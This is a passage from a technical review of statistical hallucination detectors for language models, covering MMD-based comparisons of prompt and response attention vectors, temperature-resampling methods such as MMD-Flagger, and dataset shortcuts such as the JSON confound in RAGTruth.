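Oblovatny and colleagues designed the method for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and puts them in the prompt along with the question. An answer is grounded if those documents support it, so comparing the response with the prompt is a natural way to look for hallucinations. The method works as follows:

1. Run the language model over the prompt and the response, and record the vector that each attention head produces for each token. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads, and each vector has 128 numbers.
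2. For one head, put the prompt tokens' vectors in one sample and the response tokens' vectors in the other.
3. Compute the MMD between the two samples and turn it into a score.
4. Do the same for a few other heads, chosen beforehand on labelled answers, and average the scores.

Rejecting the null hypothesis, that the prompt's and response's token vectors come from the same distribution, means little here. The hypothesis is almost certainly false even when the answer is correct, because a prompt contains instructions, passages and a question, while a response is an answer. The method therefore relies on the size of the difference.

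The two samples also differ greatly in size. In CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, prompts to Llama-2 7B average 546 tokens and responses only 10. Ten response tokens give 45 distinct pairs for estimating the similarity within the response. A one-token response gives no pairs, so the unbiased estimate is undefined.

### The 2025 version: closer means hallucinated

The 2025 version uses a distance-based kernel from the family that gives the energy distance, and treats a small MMD as a sign of hallucination. Oblovatny and colleagues suggest that a hallucinating model often rephrases the prompt superficially, while a grounded answer requires substantive reasoning and so moves further from the prompt's wording. This explanation does not fit grounded answers copied from a passage in the prompt, which would lie very close to the prompt.

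The method was tested on the question-answering part of *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 responses from six models. Two people marked the unsupported passages in each response, and they agreed on whether there were any in 91.8% of responses. The labels are based on faithfulness to the source documents, so a detail missing from those documents counts as a hallucination even if it may be true.

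| Detector | AUROC, Llama-2-7B | AUROC, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, untrained kernel | 0.741 | 0.772 |
| MMD, deep kernel trained on labels | 0.770 | 0.865 |
| SAPLMA probe | 0.731 | 0.841 |

SAPLMA is a small neural network trained to classify hidden states, so it also needs labels. The untrained kernel did slightly better than SAPLMA on one model and clearly worse on the other. The trained kernel beat SAPLMA on both, by 0.039 and 0.024 AUROC. RAGTruth's standard test set has 150 questions for this task, and at that size each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The trained kernel's lead is therefore weak evidence that distances to the prompt add anything to what a classifier can learn from hidden states.

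The training also differs from that of the deep two-sample kernels described earlier. Liu and colleagues trained their kernel to tell one sample from the other, which here would mean telling prompt tokens from response tokens. Oblovatny and colleagues trained theirs on labels for whole answers, so that the distance separates hallucinated answers from grounded ones. Such training can produce features in which hallucinated answers lie closer to their prompts, and the opposite objective might produce features in which they lie further away. Only the results for the untrained kernel are evidence about where hallucinated answers lie without such training.

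Oblovatny and colleagues also compared the MMD with two other distances between clouds of points. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any point and its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, so a single unusual token can determine it. The Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed version of the earth mover's distance, takes every token into account, as the MMD does.

### The 2026 version: further means hallucinated

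The 2026 version uses a Laplacian kernel and the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD. It then computes a p-value for each head with the wild bootstrap, using weights that change slowly along the text. The head's score is one minus this p-value, and a high score counts as a sign of hallucination. The final score is the average of the scores from up to six heads.

Oblovatny and colleagues connect this direction with natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They report a strong correlation between their score and the output of an NLI model. The idea is that an answer that follows from the prompt lies closer to it than an unsupported answer does.

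Some of the same researchers had already developed this idea with a different distance in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025). Their detector, TOHA, sets the distance between two tokens to $1-w$ if one attends to the other with weight $w$. It then finds the smallest total length of links that connect every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. A response token that attends to a prompt token with weight 0.7 can be connected by a link of length 0.3, while one that attends only weakly to other tokens adds almost 1 to the total. Bazarova and colleagues interpret the total as a measure of how novel the response is relative to the prompt.

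The 2026 version adapts their method for choosing heads. For each head, they computed the average distance for labelled hallucinated answers minus the average distance for labelled grounded ones. They ranked the heads by this difference, from most positive to most negative, and kept the top k heads, with k at most ten and chosen to give the highest AUROC on the same labelled answers.

The table compares the 2026 version with its best baseline and with TOHA. The MS MARCO questions and the news articles in the CNN/DM rows come from RAGTruth, and SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset. The two papers' results are comparable because they give the same figures for the baselines they share.

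| Dataset | Model | MMD | Best baseline | TOHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.68 (max entropy) | 0.76 |
| MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B | 0.64 | 0.65 (max entropy) | 0.65 |
| MS MARCO | Llama-2-13B | 0.65 | 0.62 (max entropy) | 0.67 |
| CNN/DM | Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 0.60 (max entropy) | 0.60 |
| CNN/DM | Llama-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.59 (max entropy) | 0.56 |
| CNN/DM | Llama-2-13B | 0.55 | 0.56 (LLM-Check) | 0.56 |
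| SQuAD | Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.92 (HaloScope) | 0.96 |
| SQuAD | Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.75 (EigenScore) | 0.87 |
| SQuAD | Llama-2-13B | 0.94 | 0.84 (P(True)) | 0.88 |

Max entropy uses only the model's uncertainty about its next token. LLM-Check uses internal states, EigenScore compares several sampled answers, and P(True) prompts a language model to judge whether the answer is correct. The MMD scores more than 0.03 above the best baseline in only one row, Llama-2-13B on SQuAD. On news summaries it is barely better than chance. TOHA does better than the MMD in seven of the nine rows.

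On CoQA, the MMD scored 0.73 for Mistral-7B, 0.68 for Llama-2-7B and 0.84 for Llama-2-13B. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.83, 0.76 and 0.76 respectively for the same models.

The results for XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, contain an error. In the main comparison, the XSum column repeats the SQuAD column for all ten methods and all three models, so the AUROCs listed for the MMD are 0.93, 0.78 and 0.94. In the paper's ablations, the MMD scores 0.59, 0.55 and 0.60 on XSum. Bazarova and colleagues give separate XSum results, in which the best baselines reach 0.71, 0.64 and 0.60. If the ablation figures are correct, the MMD scores below the best baseline on two models and equals it on the third.

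### Choosing heads without labelled hallucinations

The 2026 version also tests choosing the heads without labelled hallucinations, using pairs of sentences from NLI data in place of prompts and responses. With heads chosen on SNLI, the AUROC on MS MARCO was 0.69 for Mistral-7B, 0.65 for Llama-2-7B and 0.59 for Llama-2-13B, close to the results with labelled hallucinations. On SQuAD, the AUROC stayed at 0.94 for Llama-2-13B but fell from 0.78 to 0.54 for Llama-2-7B.

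Oblovatny and colleagues call this mode fully unsupervised, which is too strong. It needs NLI labels, and the choice of NLI dataset matters a great deal:

| Heads chosen on | SQuAD, Mistral-7B | SQuAD, Llama-2-7B | SQuAD, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| ANLI | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| MNLI | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Without labelled hallucinations, no one could tell that MNLI is the wrong choice. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) similarly object to earlier detectors that rely on selected heads and layers, arguing that the best selection depends on the dataset and the model. TOHA's heads seem more stable. Bazarova and colleagues found four heads in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-2-7B that separated hallucinated from grounded answers well on all three datasets they compared.

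### Why did the direction reverse?

Neither version reports an experiment that explains the reversal. Judging from how the method works, the most likely cause is the way heads are selected. Each version uses labelled answers to choose the heads that best fit the direction it assumes. If hallucinated answers lie further from the prompt in some heads and closer in others, a search among a thousand heads can find good examples of either kind.

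Such heads can appear by chance on the labelled answers, but those that do won't work on new ones. Suppose hallucination makes no difference in any of 1,024 independent heads, and the researcher selects heads using 50 hallucinated and 50 grounded answers. The gap in each head then varies by chance with a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations. The most positive head will have a gap of about +0.65 and the most negative about −0.65, but on new answers both gaps disappear and the AUROC returns to 0.5.

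The result is different if the heads have real gaps of both signs. Suppose the true gaps average zero across heads, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The head with the most positive gap in the sample has a true gap of about +0.81 on average, which gives an AUROC of 0.72 on new answers. The head with the most negative gap has a true gap of about −0.81, and it also gives 0.72 if answers closer to the prompt are flagged as hallucinated. Two research teams could therefore each report a working detector from the same model and disagree about whether hallucinated answers lie further from their prompts.

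The MNLI results in the table above support this explanation. An AUROC of 0.40 to 0.43 means that, in the heads chosen on MNLI, hallucinated SQuAD answers tended to score as closer to their prompts than grounded ones. The other rows used the same kernel, score and test data, and differed only in the choice of heads. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, the AUROCs are two to three standard deviations below 0.5.

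Besides the heads, Oblovatny and colleagues changed the kernel, the score and some of the datasets between the two versions.

The choice of kernel can change which answer lies further from the prompt. A distance-based kernel counts distance however far apart two points are, while a Laplacian kernel treats all distant points as equally dissimilar. Suppose all the prompt tokens lie at 0 on a line, answer A has half its tokens at 0 and half at 10, and answer B has all its tokens at 1. The energy distance from the prompt is 5 for A and 2 for B, so A lies further away. With a Laplacian kernel of bandwidth 1, the squared MMD is 0.5 for A and 1.26 for B, so B lies further away. If hallucinated answers resembled A and grounded ones resembled B, changing the kernel would reverse which group lies further from the prompt, without any change in the heads.

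The 2025 version uses the MMD as its score, while the 2026 version uses a p-value, which also depends on the length of the answer. This change probably isn't the main reason their results differ. When Oblovatny and colleagues removed the bootstrap from the 2026 version and used the raw statistic, hallucinated answers still tended to score further from their prompts in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

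The 2026 version adds SQuAD, CoQA and XSum, but both versions use the same MS MARCO questions from RAGTruth. On these questions, the untrained 2025 method reached 0.741 for Llama-2-7B by treating answers closer to the prompt as more likely to be hallucinated, while the 2026 method reached 0.64 by treating answers further away as more likely to be hallucinated. A change of dataset therefore can't explain the opposite directions, although the two versions may have split the data differently.

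The type of hallucination may still matter within a dataset. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a passage states that 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks, but the model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. This hallucinated answer might well lie close to the prompt, since nearly all its words come from there. An invented detail, such as a name that appears in none of the passages, is more likely to lie far away. Niu and colleagues found many more such additions than contradictions, especially in question answering, which fits the direction of the 2026 version better.

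The best evidence that hallucinated answers lie further from their prompts comes from a version of TOHA that uses no labels to choose heads. Bazarova and colleagues instead took the four heads that most strongly copy tokens from earlier in the text. When a response restates a document, such a head can attend to the earlier occurrence, but when the response invents a detail, there may be no earlier occurrence to attend to. With greater distance treated as a sign of hallucination, these heads gave AUROCs of 0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on MS MARCO for Llama-2-7B, and 0.77 and 0.66 for Mistral-7B. Selection can't explain these results, because the heads weren't chosen for fitting this direction. However, the results concern attention weights in copying heads, and the MMD between the heads' output vectors may behave differently.

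An experiment could settle whether selection explains the reversal. A researcher would select heads twice, using the same labelled answers and the same kernel, once for the most positive gaps and once for the most negative. If both sets of heads beat chance on new answers, each in its own direction, then "further" and "closer" describe particular heads rather than hallucination in general. A plot of the gaps in all 1,024 heads, measured on answers not used for selection, would show how common each kind of head is.

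### What the bootstrap and the heads contribute

Oblovatny and colleagues compared their bootstrap, which uses slowly changing weights, with simpler ones. It had the best AUROC, or tied for the best, in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, but most of the differences were 0.03 or less. The exception was Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, where shuffling the labels gave 0.65, independent weights gave 0.72 to 0.75, and slowly changing weights gave 0.78.

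The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the choice can matter this little even though ignoring the dependence between tokens can make a test reject far too often. If shuffling makes every p-value too small but keeps their order, the AUROC stays the same. These results therefore don't show whether the p-values are valid.

Choosing individual heads gave better results than choosing whole layers. On SQuAD, heads scored 0.93 and layers 0.83 for Mistral-7B, while for Llama-2-7B heads scored 0.78 and layers 0.55. On MS MARCO, the difference was only 0.01 to 0.02 for these two models. Oblovatny and colleagues suggest that combining the heads in a layer dilutes the signal. The signal would also weaken if heads with opposite directions partly cancelled each other out. Heads may also have done better because these models have 32 times as many heads as layers to choose from.

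### Is a p-value a fair score?

A p-value depends on the number of tokens as well as on the distance. Suppose two answers have the same true squared MMD from a 400-token prompt, 0.02, but one has 10 tokens and the other 200. The standard deviation of the estimate under the null hypothesis is proportional to $1/m + 1/n$, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of prompt and response tokens. If the constant of proportionality is 0.2 and the tokens are independent, then:

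| Response length | $1/m + 1/n$ | Null standard deviation | Squared MMD in standard deviations | Typical score ($1-p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.1025 | 0.0205 | 1.0 | about 0.84 |
| 200 tokens | 0.0075 | 0.0015 | 13 | almost 1 |

The two answers are equally far from the prompt, but the longer one gets a higher score. Dependence between tokens reduces this effect but does not remove it, because a longer answer still carries more information.

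Niu and colleagues found that longer responses in RAGTruth tend to contain more hallucinated passages, so a score that rises with length has an advantage there even if distance is uninformative. The bootstrap ablation is consistent with an effect of length. Replacing the raw statistic with the p-value raised the AUROC by an average of 0.068 on the two RAGTruth datasets, where responses average between 142 and 267 tokens, but by only 0.008 on SQuAD and CoQA, where they average between 9 and 34. Another explanation is that the raw statistic is noisier for some answers than for others, and that the p-value corrects for this.

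The biased estimate of the squared MMD has the opposite problem, because its upward bias makes short answers look further from the prompt. The unbiased estimate avoids this, but its random error is still much larger for short answers than for long ones.

With 999 resamples, one minus the p-value also can't exceed 0.999, so all answers whose statistic is larger than every resampled value get the same score. Averaging over six heads breaks some of these ties, but among long answers the score may still fail to distinguish a moderate distance from a very large one.

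Oblovatny and colleagues consider the score's range of 0 to 1 an advantage over the raw statistic, which has no fixed range. A score of 0.95 means that, on average across heads, about 5% of the resampled statistics were as large as the observed one. This can happen with a correct answer that is worded differently from its prompt, so the score isn't the probability that the answer is hallucinated, though a user could easily misread it that way.

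To separate distance from length, a researcher could draw the same number of tokens from every response and every prompt before computing the p-value, and average over many draws. This would discard much of the information in long answers. Comparing answers of similar length, as in the controls described earlier, would discard less. If the score distinguishes hallucinated from truthful answers only when lengths vary, it is mostly measuring length.

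### Changing the documents instead

Yeh and colleagues use the MMD in a way that doesn't require selecting heads or depend on the number of tokens. They compute the model's next-token probabilities twice, once with the retrieved documents in the prompt and once with random documents in their place, keeping the question and the answer so far the same. If the probabilities hardly change, the model is probably making little use of the documents.

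Let $P_v$ and $Q_v$ be the probabilities of token $v$ with the real and the random documents, and let $E_v$ be the vector that represents this token in the model. Yeh and colleagues compute the squared MMD between the two distributions over these vectors, using the kernel

$$k(E_u, E_v) = \tfrac12\big(1 + \cos(E_u, E_v)\big).$$

The constant cancels, which leaves

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \tfrac12 \Big\lVert \sum_v (P_v - Q_v)\,\frac{E_v}{\lVert E_v\rVert} \Big\rVert^2.$$

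This is half the squared distance between two average token directions, so the kernel is not characteristic and cannot detect a change in the probabilities that leaves the average direction the same. The advantage is that a switch between two tokens with similar vectors adds little to the distance. Yeh and colleagues also tried other kernels, including the Gaussian, and found that the choice made little difference.

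The model gives the exact probability of every token, so the sum needs no sampling or bootstrap. An answer's score is the average over its tokens, so a long answer has no built-in advantage.

In LUMINA, a large MMD between real and random documents counts against hallucination, because it means that the model relies on the documents. This is the opposite direction from the 2026 version of Oblovatny and colleagues' method, but the two don't conflict. LUMINA subtracts this MMD from a measure of the model's reliance on its internal knowledge, which Yeh and colleagues estimate from how late in the layers the final prediction emerges. The combined score reached AUROCs above 0.9 on the HalluRAG dataset with all four models they tested. It assumes that the retrieved documents are relevant and contain enough correct information to answer the question. The model must also process every answer a second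 time with the random documents.

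## Can resampling at different temperatures expose a hallucination?

MMD-Flagger, a method by Mitsuzawa and Garreau, has the model answer the same prompt again at several temperatures and uses the MMD to measure how far the answer under test lies from the new answers. The comparison excludes the prompt. In machine translation tests, the method caught most hallucinations but also flagged at least half of the sound translations. With hidden states from current language models, it was no better than chance on average.

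### What temperature changes

A language model gives each candidate token a score $z_i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how these scores become probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.995% of the time at 0.1. If the scores differ by only 0.1, the model picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time even at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature therefore makes the model pick the same token consistently only where one token clearly leads.

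As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Beam search, the usual choice in machine translation, keeps several partial texts and looks for the full text with the highest overall probability, so its output can differ from greedy decoding's.

*MMD-Flagger* builds on this difference. When the model has a clear best answer, beam search and low-temperature sampling should both find it, so the distance between the beam-search output and the samples starts near zero and rises with the temperature. When there is no clear best answer, which Mitsuzawa and Garreau take as typical of hallucination, the beam-search output may differ from the low-temperature samples and lie closer to those at a moderate temperature. At high temperatures the samples still drift away from it, so the distance falls and then rises.

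In one example, the German source praises a good selection of techno and house music. Beam search produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful", followed by a remark about a clean room. A sample at temperature 0.1 described a hotel near the city centre, and one at 0.5 again mentioned helpful staff.

### From one answer to a curve

The method has five steps:

1. Take the answer under test.
2. Sample $m$ new answers to the same prompt at each of ten temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0.
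3. Turn every answer into one vector, such as the average of its word embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input) or a hidden state.
4. At each temperature, compute the squared MMD between the answer under test and the $m$ new ones.
5. Look for a dip in the resulting curve.

The first two versions of the method flag the answer if the lowest point falls anywhere above 0.1. The third scores the depth of the dip instead, so it can rank answers.

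The usual unbiased estimate is undefined for a single answer, so the third version treats this answer, $h$, as a distribution that always produces $h$. With new answers $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(h_i,h_j) - \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i} k(h,h_i) + k(h,h).$$

With a linear kernel, this estimates the squared distance from $h$ to the average answer at that temperature. It depends on the new answers only through their average, so it does not measure how much they differ from one another.

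A small example shows what affects the curve. Identical answers have a similarity of 1, and different answers have a similarity of 0. A confident model gives answer A a score of 0 and each of 20 other answers a score of −2.5. An undecided model gives those answers the same scores but also gives answer B a score of 0.1. The table shows the squared MMD without sampling error.

| Temperature | Confident model, A tested | Undecided model, A tested | Undecided model, B tested |
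|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.069 | 0.145 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.630 | 0.385 |
| 0.7 | 0.136 | 0.582 | 0.469 |
| 1.0 | 0.406 | 0.634 | 0.578 |

The undecided model produces a dip if A is the answer under test but a rising curve if B is, even though its uncertainty is the same in both cases. B is the answer that greedy decoding would give, so the method would usually pass a greedy answer however unsure the model was.

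### Translations: high recall and many false alarms

The first version used two collections of machine translations, and the second added news summaries. LFAN-HALL has 3,413 German-to-English translations, about 9% of them hallucinated. Halomi has about 2,900 translations across nine languages, about 26% of them hallucinated. Mitsuzawa and Garreau drew 25 samples at each temperature.

The second version reports recall (the share of hallucinations that the method flags) and precision (the share of flagged translations that are hallucinated). The false-alarm rates in the table follow from these figures and the share of hallucinations in each dataset.

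| Dataset and vectors | Hallucinated translations flagged | Other translations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LFAN-HALL, word embeddings | 82% | 52% |
| LFAN-HALL, first-layer hidden states | 92% | 75% |
| Halomi, word embeddings | 83% | 73% |
| Halomi, last-layer hidden states | 91% | 88% |

The word-embedding rows use the average of the token vectors, while the hidden-state rows use their concatenation. Hidden states gave the highest recall on both datasets, but mainly because the method flagged more generations overall, both truthful and hallucinated. On Halomi, the last layer barely distinguished hallucinated translations from the rest.

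A baseline that flags a translation if the model gave it a low probability did about as well, and it takes much less compute because it requires no resampling. On LFAN-HALL, it caught 122 of the 133 translations that had nothing to do with their source, while MMD-Flagger with averaged word embeddings caught 115. Of the 88 translations with spurious repetitions, the baseline caught 63 and MMD-Flagger caught 69. The baseline raised 1,285 flags in total, compared with 1,854 for MMD-Flagger.

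Mitsuzawa and Garreau found that false alarms often occur when the tested translation and the low-temperature samples mean the same thing in different words. The difference in wording creates a distance between their average word embeddings.

The summaries add little to this evidence. One set of 600 summaries came from a decoding method that controlled how closely each summary followed the article's wording. The new samples had no such control, so part of the distance could come from the difference in decoding. The other set had only 25 summaries, 11 of them hallucinated.

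### Hidden states on question answering

The third version uses short factual answers from current language models. They come from *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 4,873 answers in English, French, Spanish and German. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled each claim using a relevant Wikipedia page, and the benchmark keeps only answers where they agreed on every claim. Mitsuzawa and Garreau count an answer as hallucinated if more than half of its claims are false. They drew five samples at each of the ten temperatures, or 50 per prompt, and took hidden states from the middle layer.

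| Feature and kernel | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token hidden state, linear | 0.555 | 0.473 | 0.362 |
| Last-token hidden state, Gaussian | 0.452 | 0.569 | 0.500 |
| Ensemble of feature types | 0.624 | 0.516 | 0.754 |

The AUROCs for hidden states average 0.46 with the linear kernel and 0.51 with the Gaussian one. Gemma's value of 0.362 means that hallucinated answers tended to have shallower dips than correct ones, the opposite of the hypothesis. Reversing the score would give 0.638, but a user would need labelled answers to know to reverse it, and the Gaussian kernel shows no such reversed effect.

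The ensemble combines the scores from hidden states, word embeddings and two kinds of attention feature. It works fairly well for Gemma, where the other features probably supply most of the signal, but is barely better than chance for Llama-3.2-3B.

Hidden states can carry information about errors even when MMD-Flagger doesn't detect it. In a further experiment, Mistral-7B answered trivia questions, with ten samples at each temperature. The last-token hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.495 with MMD-Flagger but 0.794 with EigenScore, which measures how widely the hidden states of sampled answers spread. Kernel Language Entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, reached 0.828. The best feature for MMD-Flagger, taken from the attention weights, reached only 0.587. The useful signal was in how much the samples disagreed, which the shape of the temperature curve mostly doesn't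 reflect.

In one missed error, the model was asked which Glasgow group recorded the debut single "All Fall Down" in 1985, and it answered "the Jesus and Mary Chain" instead of Primal Scream. Nearly all the samples at temperature 0.1 repeated this answer. At higher temperatures the model named the Cocteau Twins, Joy Division and several others. Kernel Language Entropy detected the uncertainty, but the curve simply rose, as in the last column of the example with answers A and B.

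The way Dentan and colleagues produced their answers creates another difficulty. They sampled them at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, without beam search. Suppose the answer under test, $h$, came from temperature $\tau_0$, and the new samples use the same settings otherwise. Let $\mu_\tau$ be the mean embedding of the answers at temperature $\tau$. Averaged over possible answers to the question, the squared MMD is

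$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(h) - \mu_\tau \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(h) - \mu_{\tau_0} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_{\tau_0} - \mu_\tau \rVert^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $\tau$, and it is zero at $\tau = \tau_0$. The average curve is therefore lowest at the temperature that produced the answer, whether the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong. Flagging every minimum above 0.1 would make little sense here. The depth of the dip can still provide some information, because it reflects how much the model's average answer changes between temperatures.

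### Five samples make a noisy curve

With few samples, chance can create or hide a dip. In the earlier example, the true squared MMD for answer B at temperature 0.4 is 0.385. If all five new answers are either A or B, as they usually are, the estimate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 or 2. It is 0 about 27% of the time and at least 0.6 about 38% of the time. Errors of this size can easily create a dip in a curve whose true values rise from 0.145 to 0.578.

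If the true curve is flat and the ten estimates have independent errors of equal size, each temperature is equally likely to have the lowest value. The rule in the first two versions would then flag nine answers out of ten.

Mitsuzawa and Garreau tested sample sizes of 10, 25, 50 and 100 on the hallucinated translations in LFAN-HALL, and found that recall with 25 samples was close to recall with 100. They used only hallucinated translations, so they could not measure how sample size affects false alarms. The third version uses five samples per temperature, half the smallest number they tested.

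MMD-Flagger computes the MMD at each temperature but doesn't run a hypothesis test, so it has no null distribution, p-value or limit on the false-alarm rate. A permutation test would not help much at these sample sizes. With one tested answer and five new ones, there are only six ways to choose which answer stands alone, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6. With 25 new answers, the minimum is 1/26, or 0.038.

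Even a valid test would only test the null hypothesis that the answer comes from the same distribution as the samples at a given temperature, not whether the answer is hallucinated. For the answers in MUCH, this null hypothesis is true at the temperature that produced them, whether they are hallucinated or not.

### When the model repeats the same falsehood

If a model gives the same false answer every time, the new answers are identical to the one under test. With a Gaussian kernel, every similarity equals 1, and the estimate is $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$ at every temperature. If the model gives other answers only at high temperatures, the estimate rises there just as it does for a well-known fact. More samples, another kernel or another layer would not change this, because the same text after the same prompt produces the same hidden states.

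Small changes in wording can sometimes reveal a repeated error. Asked which swirly pattern takes its name from a town in Renfrewshire (paisley), Mistral-7B kept answering "renfrewshire spiral", "renfrew" or "renfrew spiral". MMD-Flagger detected this error, but Kernel Language Entropy did not. Correct answers can also vary in wording, which caused many of the false alarms on translations.

Other resampling methods share the blind spot. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested on five question-answering and mathematics datasets, samples ten answers and groups those that imply each other. It then computes

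$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of probability in group $c$. Counting answers as equally likely, ten answers split 5, 3 and 2 score 1.03, and ten with the same meaning score 0. The average AUROC was 0.790. Farquhar and colleagues aim only at "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they state that the method does not help with systematic errors.

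*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced EigenScore, which uses the middle-layer hidden states at the last token of ten sampled answers. It computes the matrix of covariances between the answers and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues. When the answers agree, most eigenvalues are near zero and the score is low. To catch errors that the model repeats confidently, Chen and colleagues also cap extreme values in its second-to-last layer, which they expect to make its answers vary more.

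Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats when resampled. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. As model size increased, up to 72 billion parameters, the other errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Resampling may therefore miss a larger share of the errors in larger models.

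Comparing an answer with answers to other questions avoids part of the problem. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on hidden states and tested it within the same dataset. It scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors. Adding the hidden states of a second model that read the same answer raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. Different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases.

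Resampling also takes a lot of compute for what it detects. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors under a single protocol, with five samples per question. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, the resampling methods semantic entropy and EigenScore averaged 0.625 and 0.620. Perplexity, which uses only the token probabilities of the original answer, averaged 0.760, and the supervised probe SAPLMA reached 0.810. The comparison did not include MMD-Flagger, which needs ten times as many samples.

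## What does a significant difference leave unproved?

A small p-value from a valid test is evidence that the hidden states of truthful and hallucinated generations have different distributions. Three further claims each need their own evidence: that the difference comes from truthfulness, that it is large enough to be useful, and that it will recur in new data.

### The JSON shortcut in RAGTruth

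RAGTruth, which many studies use to evaluate detectors, combines three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and writing text from structured data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that models hallucinate far more often when writing from data. Their results imply that, in the test set for Llama-2 7B, 82% of data-to-text responses contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of answers and 34% of summaries. Data-to-text responses therefore made up 54% of the hallucinated group but only 12% of the grounded group.

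A classifier that flags every data-to-text response and no others reaches an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector that compares a model's use of the supplied documents with its use of stored knowledge, reaches 0.732. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, and a linear probe on the last layer identified them with an AUROC of 1.0.

A two-sample test on the pooled responses would have the same problem. Even if truth made no difference to the hidden states within any task, the MMD between the hallucinated and grounded groups would be about 0.42 (0.54 minus 0.12) times the MMD between data-to-text responses and the rest. The test would reject the null hypothesis because of the JSON in the data-to-text task.

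Dubanowska and colleagues controlled for the shortcut by scoring each task separately:

| Responses scored | ReDeEP | SAPLMA | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks together | 0.732 | 0.749 | 0.795 |
| Question answering | 0.636 | 0.570 | 0.690 |
| Data-to-text | 0.395 | 0.548 | 0.656 |
| Summaries | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.638 |

All three detectors did worse on each individual task than on the pooled data, and the linear probe beat the other two throughout. The probe's figures come from its best layer, so they may be slightly optimistic, but they suggest that some signal remains within each task. The equivalent control in a two-sample test is to shuffle labels only within a task, just as they should be shuffled only within a question.

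### Wording and datasets as other causes

Wording can act as a shortcut too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods with a baseline that uses only the answers' wording. On the four datasets that supply the answers, the baseline's AUROC ranged from 0.69 on TruthfulQA to 0.98 on HaluEval, and it accounted for 81% of the variance in the other methods' AUROCs. The printed formula for the baseline is puzzling, because it compares the hallucinated answer with the reference and so gives only one number per pair, which can't rank the two answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe provides firmer evidence, because its AUROC on HaluEval fell greatly when the model wrote its own answers.

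Differences between datasets may also be larger than the effect of hallucination. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, argue that much of this variation lies along the direction of the question's hidden state. Their method, QAOD, takes the states at the end of the question ($h_Q$) and the answer ($h_A$), and removes the part of the answer's state that is parallel to the question's:

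$$v_\perp = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q\rVert^2}\,h_Q.$$

Yao and colleagues used linear CKA, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely two sets of data line up, to compare the hidden states of Qwen3-14B with two labels. One label marked whether a question came from a biomedical dataset or one of three general ones, and the other marked whether the answer was hallucinated. The original answer states scored 0.207 for the dataset label and 0.099 for the hallucination label. The removal lowered these scores to 0.114 and 0.068, reductions of 45% and 31%.

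A researcher who has to compare answers to different questions could run the two-sample test on $v_\perp$ as an extra check. This check wouldn't replace a design that balances the questions, because removing one direction leaves any information about the question in the other directions.

### How large is the difference?

If the distributions differ at all, a large enough sample will produce a small p-value, because the rejection threshold falls as the sample grows. Truthful and hallucinated answers will almost always differ slightly in length, topic or wording, so the null hypothesis is almost certainly false. Liu and Gandy (2026) make this point about statistical models in general in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*.

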